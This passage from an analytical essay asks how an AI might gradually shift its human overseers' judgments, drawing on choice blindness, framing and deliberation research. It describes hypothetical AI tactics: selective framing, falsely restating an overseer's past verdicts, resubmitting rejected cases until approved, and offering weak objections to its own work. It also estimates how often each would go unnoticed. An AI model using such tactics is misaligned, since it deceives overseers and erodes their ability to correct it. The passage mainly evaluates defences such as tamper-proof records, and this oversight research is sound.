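Now suppose that each round of contact with the AI shifts the overseer's view by d points on a 100-point scale, and that a share k of her accumulated shift survives until the next round. Her total shift is d after one round, d + kd after two, and d + kd + k²d after three. As long as k is below 1, the total approaches d/(1 − k). The table shows results for d = 2.

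| Share that persists (k) | Shift after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 40 | None |

(With k = 1 the formula has no limit, although a real scale has an end.)

Persistence affects the limit more than the size of one effect does. Doubling the push from 2 points to 4 doubles the limit, while raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by five, because the overseer then loses only a tenth of the accumulated shift between rounds instead of half. A push of 2 points, which most of the experiments would have been too small to detect, eventually moves the overseer as far at k = 0.9 as a push of 10 points does at k = 0.5.

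The value of k also depends on how often rounds happen. When people in the Lund surveys had merely confirmed an altered answer, about half of the shift remained after a week. If that were typical, weekly rounds would give a k of 0.5 and a limit of 4 points. Daily rounds, with the same steady rate of forgetting, would give a k of about 0.91 and a limit of about 21 points. So an overseer who works with an AI every day could drift much further than one who does so once a week, even if each contact affects both equally.

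The formula probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the tenth push works as well as the first. People may tire of an argument or start to expect it. If each push had only 80% of the force of the one before, their combined effect would never exceed 10 points, even if the overseer forgot nothing. The overseer also hears from colleagues and sees how earlier decisions turned out. The choice blindness and persuasion studies measured the effect of one session, so they can't show whether repeated pushes accumulate, fade or provoke resistance.

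### The argument for a narrow room

Some of the work overseers judge is clearly wrong, such as a program that fails its tests or a medical answer that recommends ten times the right dose. The context then hardly affects their judgment. Even Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators are probably reliable in clear cases.

This is a strong point, but it applies only if the difference is clear to the overseer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, evaluators judged answers that were simply right or wrong, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the models after training. If an AI can make a clear case look close, it can sway overseers on more than the cases that were close to begin with.

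Deception is also hard to keep up. The Lund researchers needed hidden cards or glued slips of paper, and in most experiments they swapped only two or three answers per person. In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which had eight swaps, a participant's odds of reporting a swap nearly doubled with each further one. If an AI kept misstating an overseer's past verdicts and she objected 9% of the time, the rate among the workers in *Aligning to Illusions*, the chance of at least one objection would be better than even after eight misstatements and 99% after about 50.

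That calculation treats each misstatement as an independent chance of discovery, but people differ too much for that assumption to hold. In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 workers never objected. An AI with many overseers would still soon meet one who did, but an objection exposes the AI only if someone keeps count of objections. The Swedish voters who corrected altered answers always blamed themselves for the error. An organisation that records such corrections as user errors will miss the pattern.

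A false record also leaves evidence if the true one still exists, whereas selective framing leaves none because every statement in it may be true. The case that an AI has little room to move its overseers is therefore much stronger for false records than for the kind of selection in the first illustration.

Disagreement between reviewers gives some protection, since a presentation that wins over one person may put off another. But a panel can magnify a bias that its members share. Suppose three reviewers judge a close case independently and the majority decides. If each has a 50% chance of approving, the panel approves half the time. If a favourable frame raises each reviewer's chance to 60%, the panel approves 65% of the time, and a panel of nine would approve 73% of the time. An organisation gets more protection by showing reviewers different versions of the presentation and treating a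 split vote as a reason to re-examine the case.

### Whether expertise protects overseers

The choice blindness experiments have mostly tested students, shoppers, voters and online workers. Professional reviewers have more practice and more to lose from a bad decision, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often a doctor or a security engineer would accept a false record of her own verdict.

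Experts respond to frames. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When they read survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they read death rates for the same treatments. The effect was no smaller among the physicians. Practice seems to have helped the sports card dealers with a different bias, but dealers trade cards all day and soon find out what they are worth, while a physician may never learn whether a different wording would have changed her recommendation.

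Higher stakes alone don't seem to help much, judging by Grether and Plott's real-money bets and the prize draw in Tübingen. But the sums were small, and a reviewer who could lose her job may be more careful.

Knowing the material may help more. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, showed 119 people, mostly psychology students, four films of minor crimes. After each film, participants tried to pick out the offender from six photographs, or said the offender wasn't among them. Two days later they had to explain their decisions as if to a judge, but the researchers had changed two of the four. People whose original decision was correct had 2.4 times the odds of detecting the change at some point. This link is not firmly established, since some earlier studies of witnesses found no link and one found the opposite.

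Drawing on survey research, Ghafouri and colleagues note that even well-informed people may have no stable opinion on a question they have never considered. An AI therefore probably has less room to move experts when they can check the work against something they know well, but there is little reason to expect experts to resist framing on new questions.

### Varying the frame

If someone other than the AI assigns frames at random, the 60 approvals in the first illustration fall back to 50. Randomising doesn't make any single verdict more reliable, since half the overseers still see the favourable version. An organisation can learn more by showing the same case to different people in different frames and sending it for closer review when their verdicts differ. It can also weaken the framing effect by describing each option completely.

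Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building their consistency tests into preference datasets from the start. These tests identify unstable judgments but don't show what those judgments should have been.

The result also depends on which frames are included. If three frames each get 60% approval and a fourth gets 40%, picking one at random gives 55% approval on average, rather than the 50% expected with one frame of each kind. An AI that writes the alternatives could therefore include mostly favourable ones. Some frames, such as a confident tone, are hard to vary because they are part of the answer itself.

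Developers could also let overseers say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". This option would keep some arbitrary verdicts out of the data, but people with weak preferences might also choose it to save effort, and the developer would then lose information about those preferences.

### Keeping a record the AI cannot change

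An organisation could store each verdict as soon as the overseer gives it, along with her reasons and confidence, in a record that the AI can't alter. This is the most dependable protection against false records because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or willingness to complain.

Research on eyewitnesses shows why the record should include confidence. Sagana and colleagues asked people how sure they were just after choosing a photograph and again after seeing what was presented as their choice. Average confidence fell from 69% to 44% when the researchers had changed the choice, but only from 71% to 66% when they hadn't. People objected on the spot to 19% of the changes. Even if everyone who objected had dropped from average confidence to zero, that would explain only about half of the 25-point fall, so many of those who said nothing had evidently become less sure too.

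Sagana and colleagues conclude that investigators should record a witness's confidence before giving any feedback. If an overseer's confidence falls sharply after she reads an AI's summary of her verdict, that would be a reason to check the summary, even if she hasn't complained.

Accurate records can also influence people. An overseer who sees her old verdict before she judges a case again may repeat it to stay consistent, and the repetition would look like independent confirmation. She should therefore give her new verdict before she sees the old one.

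### Asking again

Asking people to recall a judgment before they see the record of it may help them catch errors. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund experiment with the same photographs and three swaps per person. For two of the swaps, they asked people to look at the photograph and explain the choice, as in the original. For the other, they handed the photograph back face down, and before the person turned it over, an interviewer helped her recall the moment of choosing by asking what she had been seeing, hearing and feeling. This interview raised detection from about a third of the swaps to 80%.

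The interview added time and attention as well as recall, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the effect. The method also required a trained interviewer. A simpler version would have overseers write down their verdict and main reason from memory before they see the AI's summary. That might work less well, but it would prevent them from copying their answer from the summary.

Asking people a question can also change what they do later, as it did with computer purchases. Whoever decides when to ask again can exploit the variation in people's answers. Suppose an AI may resubmit a rejected case, and an overseer with no settled view has a 50% chance of approving it each time. Two attempts give a 75% chance of approval, and three give 88%. The organisation, rather than the AI, should therefore choose which cases to repeat, and it should keep every answer instead of only the last.

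### Considering the opposite and deliberating in groups

An overseer can also deliberately look for reasons against her first view. In 2000, the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested this with German car experts, who valued a used car after hearing a high or low figure from its owner. The figure influenced their estimates, but less when they first had to give reasons against it.

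But telling people to consider the opposite can introduce a bias as well as remove one, as the query theory experiments on mugs suggest. An organisation could have half its overseers begin with reasons to approve and the other half with reasons to reject. The overseers should also think of the reasons themselves or get them from an independent critic, since an AI that supplied the objections to its own work could choose weak ones.

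The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. In America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in the United States in 2019, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on several divisive issues.

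Such changes may reflect better information, but they don't show that the new opinions are harder to move. The result also depends on who takes part. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had groups of mostly like-minded people in Colorado discuss political questions, and the views within each group became more extreme and more uniform. A review team whose members all work with the same AI could have a similar problem. To guard against this, members could record their verdicts before the discussion, and the organisation should have someone other than the AI prepare the briefing. *Aligning to Illusions* also recommends having annotators state their criteria before they commit to a choice, though Wu didn't test whether this helps.

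### Inviting people to report errors

The simplest precaution is to tell overseers that records sometimes contain errors and ask them to report any they find, which seems to help a little. Sagana and colleagues warned one group about procedural errors before they saw the photographs, warned two groups only afterwards, and didn't warn a control group. The warnings made no significant difference to how many changes people eventually detected. But judging by their statistics, the group warned early objected on the spot to about 30% of the changes, compared with 14% to 19% in the other groups, none of which had been warned by then.

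The difference from the control group alone was not statistically significant, but the early warning did significantly better than each of the later ones. Immediate objections matter most in oversight, because an AI may act on an approval long before any debriefing.

More explicit instructions don't solve the problem either. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) found that people online still accepted some false feedback after being told to look for it. Doubts about the source also wear off quickly. In the second experiment by Marchant and colleagues, an actor posing as a fellow participant praised the laboratory to some students and criticized it to others. At the first swap, 25% of those who had heard criticism objected, compared with none of those who had heard praise. By the third swap, the rates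 were 15% and 14%. An online experiment with 442 people, which used a welcome message to make the researchers seem more or less experienced, also found a difference only at the first swap.

Suspicion makes people reject accurate records too. In the online experiment, people objected to 3.9% of unswapped choices when the researchers seemed inexperienced and 2.4% when they seemed competent. Vogel (2024) reports in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that people sometimes rejected the option they wanted because they thought they had reached it through a wrong action. Marchant and colleagues suggest that people report a mismatch when their sense that something is wrong passes a threshold, which depends on how likely they think errors are and on the downside of speaking up. A lower threshold leads to more objections, both correct and mistaken.

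Mistaken objections can outnumber correct ones when false records are rare. Suppose 10 records in 1,000 are false, and overseers object to 20% of the false ones and 2.5% of the accurate ones, roughly the rates in Marchant and colleagues' first experiment. They would raise 2 correct objections and about 25 mistaken ones. An organisation that had to investigate each objection might soon stop taking them seriously. With sealed copies of the original verdicts, it could settle all 27 immediately and find the 8 false records nobody had questioned. Inviting overseers to object would still be useful for problems that a copy of the verdict can't reveal, such as a summary that leaves out the fact that made the overseer hesitate.
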